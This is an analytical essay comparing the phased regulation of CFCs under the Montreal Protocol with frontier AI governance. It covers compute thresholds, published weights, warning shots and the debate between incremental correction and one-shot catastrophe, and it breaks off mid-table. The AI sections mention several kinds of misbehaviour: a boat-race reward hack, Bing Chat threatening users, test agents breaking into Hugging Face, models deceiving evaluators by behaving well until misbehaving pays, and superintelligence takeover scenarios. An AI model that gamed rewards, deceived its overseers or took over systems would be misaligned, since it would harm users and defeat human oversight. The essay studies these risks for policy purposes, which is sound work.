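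The order in which limits and substitutes arrived also differed between uses. Spray-can makers already had other propellants when the United States banned CFCs in 1978, whereas refrigerator makers faced limits before their substitute was ready. Many electronics firms and foam makers changed their processes instead of waiting for a new chemical. In 1988, after governments had agreed on the treaty's limits but a year before the first ones applied, American makers of foam food packaging announced that they would phase out CFCs nationwide.

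### Whether the aerosol ban changed American interests

The American aerosol ban left CFC manufacturers with too many factories, which made it hard to raise prices. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers also lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. European companies continued to sell CFCs for sprays. American producers therefore had less profit to protect and more reason to want the same rules for their competitors.

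The ban also made it easier for the American government to ask other countries to act. In 1983 it proposed an international ban on CFC sprays, which would have cost the United States almost nothing because its own ban was already in place. The proposal would have been expensive for British producers, which helps explain why Britain opposed it.

But the ban did not immediately make American officials or companies support an agreement. In 1982 members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known then what they had since learned. American industry also fought the 1983 proposal, fearing it would lead to further limits. The ban helped the treaty's supporters only after the ozone forecasts worsened and new regulation looked likely.

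The ban made a treaty harder for Americans to accept in one respect, because Europeans could meet part of a 50% cut by giving up CFC sprays and Americans had already done so. The United States still demanded larger cuts than the Europeans did. Part of the difference may predate the ban, since Americans had worried more about ozone than most Europeans from the start. That concern could have caused both the ban and the later support for a treaty, so the ban's own effect is hard to isolate.

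### Whether the treaty would have been tightened without the ozone hole

Governments would probably have tightened the treaty somewhat even if no ozone hole had appeared. They had already scheduled a review for 1990, and a major 1986 assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization had concluded that growing CFC use would cause large ozone losses. DuPont's scientists reached a similar conclusion that year with standard models, which did not predict the hole. Once companies found that replacing CFCs was cheaper than expected, they would also have had less reason to oppose further cuts.

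Under the older science, the case for ending CFCs altogether would have been much weaker. EPA left the Ozone Trends Panel's findings out of its 1988 analysis, so its figures roughly show how further cuts looked without them. Raising the worldwide CFC cut from 50 to 80% added only $56 billion to net benefits of almost $3.5 trillion. That gain was worth having, but it would not have persuaded many governments to hurry when they expected the existing treaty to limit ozone loss to about 2%.

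The hole changed that calculation, because closing it required chlorine levels to fall, not just stop rising. Haas records that in October 1987, weeks after the signing, the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible for the hole, and called for immediate further cuts.

It is less clear how much of the hole's effect came from public alarm. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the image of a hole attracted attention that a gradual decline never could have. Pielke cites an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems and fewer than half of respondents were seriously concerned about it. The poll does not show whether concern had risen since 1985, but it suggests that the hole did more to persuade scientists, officials and companies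 than to create overwhelming public pressure.

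## When does early partial action followed by tightening avert harm?

A small first restriction averts harm if it keeps a danger below the damaging level until stricter ones take effect. This depends on how early the warning comes, how fast the danger builds up, and whether the first step makes the next one easier or harder. The political scientists Morone and Woodhouse developed a general version of this approach in a book first published in 1986. They thought the international cooperation needed to protect the ozone layer was unlikely, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later.

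### Intelligent trial and error

Morone and Woodhouse studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene splicing, ozone loss and the greenhouse effect to learn why the United States had escaped disaster from its riskiest civilian technologies. They expected to find that regulators had bungled, but found what they called a "surprisingly intelligent process", though it was incomplete in every case.

In ordinary trial and error, a government tries a policy, watches what happens and corrects it. This works if mistakes do bearable damage and people can recognise them fairly soon. Where mistakes could be catastrophic, experts often try to calculate the best policy in advance, but that requires information nobody has yet. Morone and Woodhouse recommend changing the situation so that trial and error becomes safe enough to use. Their method has five elements:

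| Element | What regulators do | Example outside ozone | Ozone policy by 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect against the worst | Ban, limit or contain the danger | Engineers put early reactors inside containment buildings | A few countries banned most CFC sprays |
| Err towards caution | Plan for worse than they expect | Engineers designed reactors for higher temperatures than were likely | The United States acted on a theory but left other uses alone |
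| Test | Run experiments before accidents supply the answer | Biologists simulated the worst cases of gene splicing in the laboratory | Chemists tested single reactions, but nobody could test the whole atmosphere |
| Set priorities | Study the gravest risks first | A federal committee picked a few chemicals a year for testing | Sprays came first because people needed them least |
| Learn from experience | Look for mistakes and correct them | Regulators changed operator training after the Three Mile Island reactor accident | Scientists monitored ozone, but natural variation hid small losses |

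The regulation of gene splicing came closest to the full method. In the mid-1970s, scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause epidemics. The National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Researchers then tested the worst cases they could think of, and the results were reassuring. The agency relaxed its rules in 1978 and again in 1981, and by spring 1982 it no longer prohibited any class of experiment.

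Those rules started strict and became looser, the reverse of what happened with CFCs. The method allows both, because regulators are supposed to tighten or loosen their first precautions as the evidence changes. But it requires those first precautions to guard against the worst outcome. The spray-can bans followed the method only in part, because they were cheap but left the worst outcome possible.

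Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators were worst at learning from experience, because they usually waited for mistakes to come to their attention. A fault similar to the one that set off the Three Mile Island accident had appeared several years earlier at another reactor, Davis-Besse. A report of it apparently got lost among the thousands the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received each year. Regulators therefore need to decide in advance who will look for problems and what will happen when one is found.

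Slow feedback calls instead for trying several options at once. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project could not wait to see which method of enriching uranium worked best, so it pursued several. A government can likewise develop several substitutes for a dangerous chemical at the same time, but it cannot run parallel trials of a global danger, since there is only one atmosphere.

In a 1993 chapter, Woodhouse and the British technology scholar David Collingridge presented intelligent trial and error as a supplement to incrementalism, the theory, associated with Charles Lindblom, that governments make policy through small successive changes. In a passage quoted in *Incrementalism*, they complained that the older theory "has not spawned a lively research tradition". Intelligent trial and error adds precautions and deliberate learning, which small steps do not guarantee, since a government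 can also approach a disaster in small steps.

The Los Angeles Times' 1986 review, *Warding Off Technological Calamities*, praised the book but objected that it treats decisions about risk as if reason governed them. The book deliberately leaves out lobbying, party politics and the media, which makes it less useful for predicting whether a second step will follow the first. After 1978, for example, organised opposition helped to stop American regulators' sensible plan for further limits on CFCs.

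### The verdict on ozone before the treaty

Morone and Woodhouse judged that American ozone policy had followed "a very sensible sequence". Scientists had detected the threat, the government had taken affordable steps against it, and research had continued. They described the aerosol ban as a way of "buying time" to measure the danger and invent new kinds of regulation, such as the EPA's proposed auction of production rights. They also admired how the warning had arisen. Researchers pursuing their own interests in the atmosphere had come to serve as a system for watching for threats to ozone, though nobody had set one up.

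Their main doubt was whether the ban had been cautious enough, given how long CFCs stay in the air. The delay gained from the ban was also ending. By the mid-1980s the world was releasing as much ozone-depleting material as it had at the height of the controversy, because growth in other uses and other countries had offset the American cuts.

They were more pessimistic about other governments, because countries did not all have the same reason to act, and concluded that "cooperative international action, while required, is improbable". A reviewer had the same worry in January 1987, asking in the Christian Science Monitor's *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks* how nations would work together on a hazard that crossed borders. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol eight months later.

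The forecast was reasonable at the time, since most governments had refused in March 1985 to limit CFCs. Its weakness was the assumption that each country's incentives would stay the same. The treaty's trade restrictions and its fund for developing countries later changed them.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why regulation is hard to time. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harm, changing it has become slow and expensive. He called this the dilemma of control. It still shapes debates about when to regulate, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) applies it to AI.

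His main example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. *Decision Making About Biotechnology* similarly describes how new technologies gain economic, political and intellectual momentum and then become hard to improve.

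CFCs became hard to replace in some products much sooner than in others. A deodorant maker could change propellants without affecting anyone else's product, whereas refrigerator makers had designed their machines around the coolant. So in 1978 regulators could still have CFCs replaced cheaply in aerosols, even though they were already hard to replace in other products.

Collingridge thought that people make decisions about new technologies in ignorance of their effects, so he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He recommended choosing options that let people discover mistakes quickly and correct them easily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that scholars often cite the dilemma but pay much less attention to his remedies. These include keeping several technical options available and choosing systems that still perform well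 when something goes wrong. Many small units, for instance, leave more room for change than a few very large ones. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also notes that he did not consider the dilemma insurmountable.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, argues that flexibility is expensive and that nobody can decide how much to pay for without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such forecasts. For example, in 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, let alone the damage they would do. Developers with an urgent goal may also have good reason to accept a less flexible design.

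Croy concludes that people usually know something before it is too late to act, and should keep at least some easily corrected options open while they learn more. The CFC case supports him. In the 1970s, scientists kept revising their estimates of how much ozone CFCs would destroy, but they already knew that the gases would stay in the air for decades. That was enough to show that a rule that was too strict would be easier to correct than one that was too weak, because the effects of a weak rule would last.

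### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who advised Morone and Woodhouse on their project, was much more doubtful than they were about acting in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and recover from them. He thought governments should rely mainly on resilience and save anticipation for dangers they can predict well and know how to prevent.

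He argued that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur. Money spent preventing dangers that never occur can't be used when an unexpected one does, whereas wealth, knowledge and skilled people are useful against almost any danger. Preventive measures can also cause harm, and requiring proof of safety before any trial stops people from learning through trials. Richer societies tend to be safer, so slowing growth for the sake of safety can make people less safe.

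Some of the evidence in *Averting Catastrophe* supports him. The book cites estimates that one safety device for nuclear reactors cost $3 billion per life saved, while highway safety programmes cost $140,000. The history of pesticides also shows people recovering from mistakes. Farmers and chemists learned from dead bees, arsenic in orchard soils and contaminated fruit, and later from the harm DDT did to wildlife. They eventually adopted compounds that break down much faster, but persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

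The ozone case partly supports Wildavsky. Scientists predicted a gradual global loss of ozone and were surprised by a sudden loss over Antarctica. They detected it through the long British record of ozone measurements at Halley Bay, the kind of general capacity Wildavsky valued. The chemical industry's skill then helped it develop substitutes quickly.

But resilience works only if the danger recedes soon after people respond to it. A farmer can stop using a pesticide that breaks down in weeks and see the benefit the next season. Damage from CFCs lasts for decades, however rich and skilled people are, so a strategy based mainly on recovery is poorly suited to long-lived pollutants like these. The case for some early action is strong even when forecasts are poor, and a simple calculation shows how much that action can achieve.

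### A worked example

Imagine the atmosphere as a single box. A factory adds a gas to it at a rate of E units a year, and natural processes remove a fixed share of whatever is there. If C is the amount of gas in the box and τ is its lifetime in years, the amount changes each year by:

dC/dt = E − C/τ

Suppose the lifetime is 50 years, the box starts empty, and the factory emits one unit a year from year 0. The amount after t years is then:

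C(t) = 50 × (1 − e^(−t/50))

This gives 16.5 units at year 20 and 22.6 at year 30. Without limits, the gas would eventually level off at 50 units, when removal matched emissions.

Now suppose the government halves emissions at year 20. The gas heads towards 25 units instead of 50, starting from the 16.5 already there:

C(t) = 25 − 8.5 × e^(−(t−20)/50)

By year 30 it has reached only 18.0. If emissions stop completely at that point, the amount falls from then on, so 18.0 is the peak. The table compares this policy with two others, for a gas that starts doing damage at 20 units and for one that starts at 17:

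| Policy | Peak | Time above 20 units | Time above 17 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at year 30 | 22.6 | About 10 years | About 23 years |
| Halve at year 20, stop at year 30 | 18.0 | None | About 10 years |
| Stop at year 20 | 16.5 | None | None |

The half-measure works as well as an immediate stop if damage begins at 20 units, and it gives industry ten more years to find substitutes. If damage begins at 17, it doesn't prevent harm, although it shortens the period of harm by more than half. At year 20, the government may have no way of knowing at which level damage begins.

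The delay differs even more between the two thresholds. Without any cut, the gas would pass 20 units in the middle of year 25, and halving emissions postpones that by about 21 years. Halving postpones the crossing of 17 units by little more than two years, because at year 20 the gas is only half a unit below that level. A larger first step would have made the threshold less important. Cutting emissions by two-thirds at year 20 would let the gas level off at about 16.7 units, below both thresholds, even without a second step.

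Delay did more harm in the real atmosphere than in the box model, because CFC output was growing until 1975 and each year of delay added more gas than the one before. Global ozone loss grew gradually, without a sharp threshold, but the Antarctic hole behaved more like a threshold. There, the spray-can bans resembled a partial measure that fails to avert harm. Mégie similarly calculated that halving world production in 1978 would have delayed the harm by only eight years.

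### Four conditions

Early partial action followed by tightening can avert harm only if a warning comes before the danger reaches a damaging level. The warning can come before any harm is measured, and for slow pollutants it usually must. Molina and Rowland's theory gave governments time to limit ozone loss over most of the world. But it did not predict the Antarctic hole, and chlorine there had reached the level at which large losses began before anyone knew that such a level existed. Regulators seldom know where the threshold lies, so it is risky to take a first step that works only if the threshold is high.

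Correction must also end emissions before the gas accumulates to a damaging level. Correction lasts from the first warning until emissions stop, including the years spent negotiating and developing substitutes. In the example, a government that needs ten years from year 20 to end emissions can't keep the gas below 20 units, because it reaches that level in five and a half years. Halving emissions first gives the government enough time. Even after emissions stop completely, the gas declines by only about 2% a year. Correction therefore has to begin well before the gas reaches the damaging level, and a partial cut is most useful when a full one is known to take a long time.

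Third, the first step must be cheap and must not weaken the second. If it is expensive, governments will wait for proof. If it satisfies the public or uses up the easy reductions, the next step may come too late. In the example, halving emissions still averts harm at 20 units if it delays the complete stop from year 30 to year 46, but not if the delay extends to year 50. A first step can therefore be worthwhile even if it causes some complacency, up to a limit that regulators cannot know in advance.

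Some early CFC restrictions made later tightening harder, while others made it easier. The spray-can bans were cheap but used up the easiest reductions, whereas the 1987 cuts created a market for substitutes, which gave companies a reason to accept stricter limits. Low cost alone is therefore a poor guide to a good first step, and it helps more if the step makes it profitable to prepare for the next one.

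Finally, people must be able to survive the errors, and the damage must stop growing once they correct them. The ozone hole met these conditions partly by luck. It opened over a continent with almost no inhabitants, it closes each summer, and it should disappear as chlorine declines. As Crutzen pointed out, if industry had relied on bromine instead of chlorine, the first sign of error might have been a worldwide loss of ozone.

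Meeting this condition can make up for failing to meet the first. Governments missed the Antarctic threshold but still had time to end CFC production, because the mistake was serious but not final. Where a single mistake could be final, later tightening cannot repair it, so Morone and Woodhouse's first element requires containment or prohibition from the start. Regulators can relax the rules if tests show that the danger is smaller than they feared.

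## How does AI differ from CFCs as something to regulate?

AI lacks most of the features that made CFCs manageable to regulate. Governments could count CFCs by the tonne, scientists traced most of the harm to chlorine, and manufacturers found other ways to do the same jobs. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and no substitute that has the same abilities without the danger. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also improves much faster than CFC production grew. But regulators have some advantages with AI that they lacked with CFCs. For example, a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody could remove CFCs from the stratosphere.

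| Condition | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to limit | Tonnes, weighted by ozone depletion potential | Computing power used in training, a rough guide to danger |
| Cause of harm | Chlorine in the stratosphere | Several possible causes, with no agreement on their size |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals and processes | None that separates the ability from the danger |
| Producers | About 38 companies | A few at the frontier, with others months behind |
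| Military and commercial value | Useful but replaceable | Rival states see a strategic advantage |
| Verification | Trade records and measurements of the air | Chip supplies offer a check, but software is hard to detect |
| Speed | Output doubled in about seven years | Task length doubles in about three to seven months |
| Reversibility | The gases decline over decades | Developers can withdraw hosted models but not published ones |

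### What a limit would count

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, is the closest AI equivalent to tons of CFCs. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than anyone had used by then, according to an article in Lawfare. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have set a worldwide limit on compute.

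A tonne of CFC-12 does roughly the same damage whichever year a factory makes it, but a given amount of compute produces a more capable model as algorithms improve. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that these improvements and cheaper hardware keep making capable models easier to build. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering a compute limit for it to stay equally strict.

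Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that compute is a poor guide to danger but defend using it to decide which developers must register their models. If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, its developer fills in some unnecessary forms. A rule that stopped companies from deploying models would require weighing benefits and drawbacks more carefully. Regulators could instead test models for dangerous abilities, but the tests are still unreliable. The paper cites a study which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

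### Causes of harm and substitutes

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI into three groups. People may misuse AI, for example to design a biological weapon. A system may pursue goals its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. AI may also damage society without anyone intending harm, for instance through mass unemployment. A rule against one of these dangers may do nothing about the others. The CFC dispute was narrower because chemists could test each step from the release of CFCs by spray cans to the loss of ozone.

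Comparisons between ozone and AI sometimes concern different harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for addressing AI's environmental harms, such as emissions from powering data centres. Officials can measure those emissions much as they measured CFCs, but measuring them would not help with misuse or misalignment.

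Experts disagree most about AI's gravest danger, human extinction. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) acknowledge that scientists have reached no consensus on how likely it is. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can soundly estimate the probability of such an event, because there are no comparable past cases and no precise model to calculate it from. Ozone forecasters did have a model, although it was unstable.

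Chemists could replace CFCs because the useful property was separable from the harmful one. A refrigerator needs a fluid that evaporates and condenses at suitable temperatures, and they could find one without chlorine. In AI, the same ability may be both useful and dangerous. Grey and Segerie give the example of a system that writes better code and so might also write code to copy itself.

Researchers might still find safer ways to build equally capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of training a system to maximise a single score over a long period, because it may learn an unwanted shortcut. In one well-known case, a program learned to steer a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research into designs less prone to such shortcuts. These would be the nearest equivalent to HFC-134a, but nobody yet knows whether they would remove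 the danger in the most capable systems.

Regulators could also begin with the least essential uses of AI, as they did with CFCs in spray cans. Banning those uses would prevent harm from them, but a general-purpose model would keep all its abilities.

### Producers, rivals and verification

Few companies work at the frontier of AI. Grey and Segerie reproduce a 2025 safety index that graded seven developers, two of them Chinese, on how well they had prepared for extreme risks. None scored above a D. A group this small would be even easier to bring together than the CFC makers were, but other organisations can catch up quickly.

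Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that AI has no physical bottleneck, because its core techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. By contrast, governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because making them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

Other researchers see advanced chips as a partial bottleneck. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling the supply of chips as governments control uranium and plutonium. Such controls could restrict who trains the largest models but would do much less to limit the use of models that people have already copied.

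Military rivalry makes limits on AI harder to agree on than limits on CFCs. CFCs had military uses, but armed forces had no reason to prefer them once alternatives worked, and Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) count military organisations among those that developed the alternatives. With AI, a state may fear that a limit would leave it permanently weaker than a rival. Hatz recounts that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The Multilateral Fund could pay a refrigerator maker to convert its factory, but it is hard to see what payment would compensate a government for military inferiority.

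Competition can undermine safety work. In one mathematical model in Hatz's review, spending more on safety could increase the overall risk if it encouraged developers to release less mature systems sooner. Closely matched rivals were particularly dangerous in the same model.

AI also lacks an independent record like the one the atmosphere provided for CFCs. When Chinese foam makers secretly used new CFC-11, scientists on distant islands could detect it without anyone's permission. But much of the evidence about AI belongs to the companies that would face regulation. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it, so other developers could not learn the cause.

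### Thirteen years and a few months

Governments took thirteen years to get from the 1974 hypothesis to the 1987 treaty. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by the time a skilled person would need. Its main figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5.

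The UK AI Security Institute gave a later estimate of the doubling time in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The table compares these rates with the growth of CFC production:

| What grew | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Doublings in 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC production, 1950–75 | 7.3 years | 1.1-fold | 2 |
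| AI task length since 2019 (METR) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 24 |
| AI task length, 80% success (UK institute) | 4.2 months | 7-fold | 37 |
| AI task length since 2024 (METR) | 89 days | 17-fold | 53 |

The AI trends are unlikely to continue for thirteen years, so the last column shows only how poorly the ozone timetable fits. One-year growth is more relevant because an adjustment, the Montreal Protocol's fastest procedure, takes slightly more than a year. Even at the slowest of these rates, AI models would handle tasks more than three times as long by the time a new limit became binding.

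The measurements also have limits. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' results by up to a quarter, and in May it said that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The satellite software that flagged the lowest ozone readings in 1983 had a similar weakness.

AI's ability to complete longer tasks does not immediately lead to more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new abilities affect the economy slowly, because companies must first build products and reorganise their work. But they acknowledge that an attacker can skip those steps, so the speed of AI progress matters more for misuse than for jobs. Some corrections are also faster than they were for CFCs, because a developer can directly change a model that runs on its own computers, while phasing out CFCs meant waiting for owners to replace millions of old refrigerators.

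### Published weights and atmospheric lifetime

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run or alter the model. Some developers publish their weights. Once weights are published or stolen, the developer cannot recall the copies.

Publishing a model's weights resembles releasing a long-lived gas because a later ban stops only new releases. Weights are more permanent, however, since files do not decay. Halving the rate of release would slow the build-up of published models but not stop it, whereas the gas in the single-box calculation levelled off.

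A partial limit also achieves less with model weights than with CFCs. Ozone loss depended on the total amount of gas, so every tonne a country gave up helped. But once one developer publishes a model, people anywhere can copy it. If nine developers keep a dangerous model private and a tenth publishes an equally capable one, the nine have only delayed public access to those capabilities.

The danger from a model's weights may fade sooner than the danger from CFCs. Chlorine from an old refrigerator is as destructive as chlorine from a new one, but a model that finds flaws in software becomes less useful to attackers once defenders have fixed them. Help with making a biological weapon would probably stay dangerous for longer.

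Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of restricting publication because open models let more people study AI risks and build defences. They also think wide access prevents a few companies from gaining too much power. But they accept that openness would make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, harder to control if anyone built one. Open release could therefore be a sensible response to some dangers but a permanent mistake if the model were superintelligent.

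### Possible early warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident, which OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), may prove to be an early warning.

The ozone hole was harder to overlook for long than AI incidents are, because it returned every spring and several countries could measure it. The legal research group LawAI warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the European duty to report serious incidents has important limitations, so similar cases could go unreported. It cites two others that came to light later, one involving RubyGems in May 2026 and the other an Australian government health portal that June.

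People must also respond to a warning in time. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines events that might prompt action, including a pandemic caused with AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite plausibly none would produce an adequate response. *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that political groups now get such different information that they may not agree on what a disaster means. The 1987 flights could settle what caused the ozone hole, but investigators of an AI incident may establish what happened without showing what a more capable system would do.

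Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they write that any clear disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to stop it.

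### The case for learning from failures

Trial and error should in some ways work better for AI than it did for CFCs. A faulty AI system can fail within days of its release, whereas CFCs took decades to do their full damage. Developers also build models in succession, so some errors should appear in weaker models before anyone builds a stronger one. Researchers can then use those weaker models to study the problem or develop safeguards.

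Organisations also get chances to notice mistakes as they adopt a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole the paperclips or broke traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, which could let a dangerous system pass such trials. But they treat deception as an engineering problem, and expect AI to improve the methods of detecting it too.

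This argument depends on weak systems failing in ways that resemble the failures of strong ones. A system that behaves well because it cannot yet gain anything by misbehaving would pass early trials without deceiving anyone, but the results would provide little evidence of how it would behave later.

### The case that one error may be final

Yudkowsky makes that objection in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He accepts that people can learn from weaker AI, and he does not assume that a superintelligence would win instantly. But he argues that any safe experiment must use a system that cannot kill everyone, while the eventual test involves one that can. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, and a capable AI may likewise recognise which situation it is in and behave differently.

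He supports this with failures in fields that people understood much better. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, probably because fuel vapours had leaked and collected in its pipes during eleven months of weightlessness. Engineers knew the physics and had tested equipment on Earth, but they could not reproduce the whole journey. Another Mars probe, Viking 1, could receive software corrections by radio. In 1982 one correction accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, so the probe could not receive any further corrections. The Viking failure matters for tightening rules later because it shows that an error can disable the means of correcting it.

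People could revise the rules on CFCs as ozone depletion continued, but an AI that had killed or permanently disempowered humanity would leave nobody able to revise the rules on AI. Grey and Segerie argue that such risks call for prevention because nobody could learn from the failure.

Yudkowsky's argument shows why a final error would be different, but not how likely one is. According to a reply to his essay, his opponents mostly agree there will be a first critical attempt but disagree about how much earlier experiments will teach, which the examples cannot settle. Jakub Kraus also judged the book's case unfinished in his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Semafor's reviewer complained that there was no way to disprove the book's thesis. There was also no way to disprove CFC forecasts for the 2060s, but scientists could at least test the chemistry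 behind them.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prepare society to withstand harm instead of relying on limits that other developers can evade. They contend that to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict published weights and perhaps research itself, and that each new technique would create pressure for more restrictions. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions would fail and society would be unprepared.

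Their best evidence comes from cybersecurity. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and many of these tools are free. Attackers could use them, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to fix flaws first. Governments did not need to restrict the tools. The transition was still painful at times, and teenagers were able to bring down major websites.

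There are ways to help prevent biological attacks besides regulating AI, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit a practical weakness of resilience, which is that it requires many agencies, hospitals, schools and companies to act, and the American government has been poor at coordinating and funding such work. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a deeper objection on their website, in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* They argue that a superintelligence would find a route that nobody had protected. Resilience is therefore most useful against people with limited skill and accidents that leave most institutions working, and much less useful against an opponent that can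 outthink all the defenders.

### The dispute over proof

Several politicians and researchers want stronger evidence before governments impose major limits on AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing a state AI safety bill in 2024. Seventeen researchers, including Narayanan, argued the same year that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. They also called for better monitoring and research, so they were not simply recommending delay.

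Casper and colleagues reply that industries have used demands for proof to postpone regulation of tobacco, acid rain, CFCs and fossil fuels. They set three statements side by side and ask readers to guess the subject of each: one about tobacco in 1965, Singer's on climate change in 1990, and one from a 2024 letter against the California bill. They also report that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties the article did not disclose.

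The resemblance is a reason to check who benefits from delay, but it does not show that the doubts are wrong. The CFC industry's demands for proof in the 1970s served its interests, but the forecasts really were unstable. The industries also differ in how they have described the danger. CFC makers mostly played it down, while Druzin and his co-authors list the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

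Casper and colleagues are more persuasive on what to do about missing evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Uncertainty can justify delaying substantive rules, but it strengthens the case for process rules. Their fifteen proposals include independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Without such duties, a company has a reason not to record dangers, because the records might be used against it in court.

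Narayanan and Kapoor support several of the same measures and call them "evidence-seeking policies". LawAI also favours preserving governments' options while so much about AI is uncertain. The main dispute is therefore about limits on building or releasing models. Druzin and colleagues think uncertainty cannot excuse inaction where the harm might be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This disagreement is partly about values, though better evidence might narrow it.

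### The facts in dispute

The most important open question is how far lessons from weaker AI apply to stronger AI. If safeguards developed on one generation of models keep working on the next, that strengthens the case for correcting mistakes as they appear. If new abilities repeatedly defeat old safeguards, Yudkowsky's warning becomes more plausible. Neither result would be conclusive, because every experiment so far has involved systems that people could survive.

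Researchers can measure more directly how long a restriction delays the spread of an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A gap that short would do little to prevent access permanently, but it could give hospitals and software companies time to fix known weaknesses. Chip controls might lengthen the gap, while cheaper training would shorten it.

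People disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The answer may differ between software, where a defender can distribute a repair in hours, and biology, where making and delivering a vaccine takes much longer. Evidence that AI helps defenders more in cybersecurity would therefore not show that it does the same for biological weapons.

Finally, nobody outside the AI companies knows how many serious failures have gone unreported. The existing record is a fair basis for deciding whether to impose limits only if the companies already disclose nearly all of these failures. If they do not, a lack of reported disasters is weak evidence that their systems are safe.

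## Have AI rules so far started small and been tightened?

Some AI rules have started small and become stricter, but none has followed the whole course of the ozone treaty. American states have moved from requiring safety reports to requiring outside audits, and the European Union has begun questioning companies under a law it passed in 2024. But the EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, and Anthropic has dropped a pledge to pause development. Most of these rules make developers test their models and report the results, but do not limit how powerful a model can be. By contrast, even the modest 1987 treaty limited how many tonnes of CFCs a country could use.

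The table compares the main measures with four features of the Montreal Protocol.

| Measure | Early limit | Scheduled review | Quick route to stricter limits | Pressure on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
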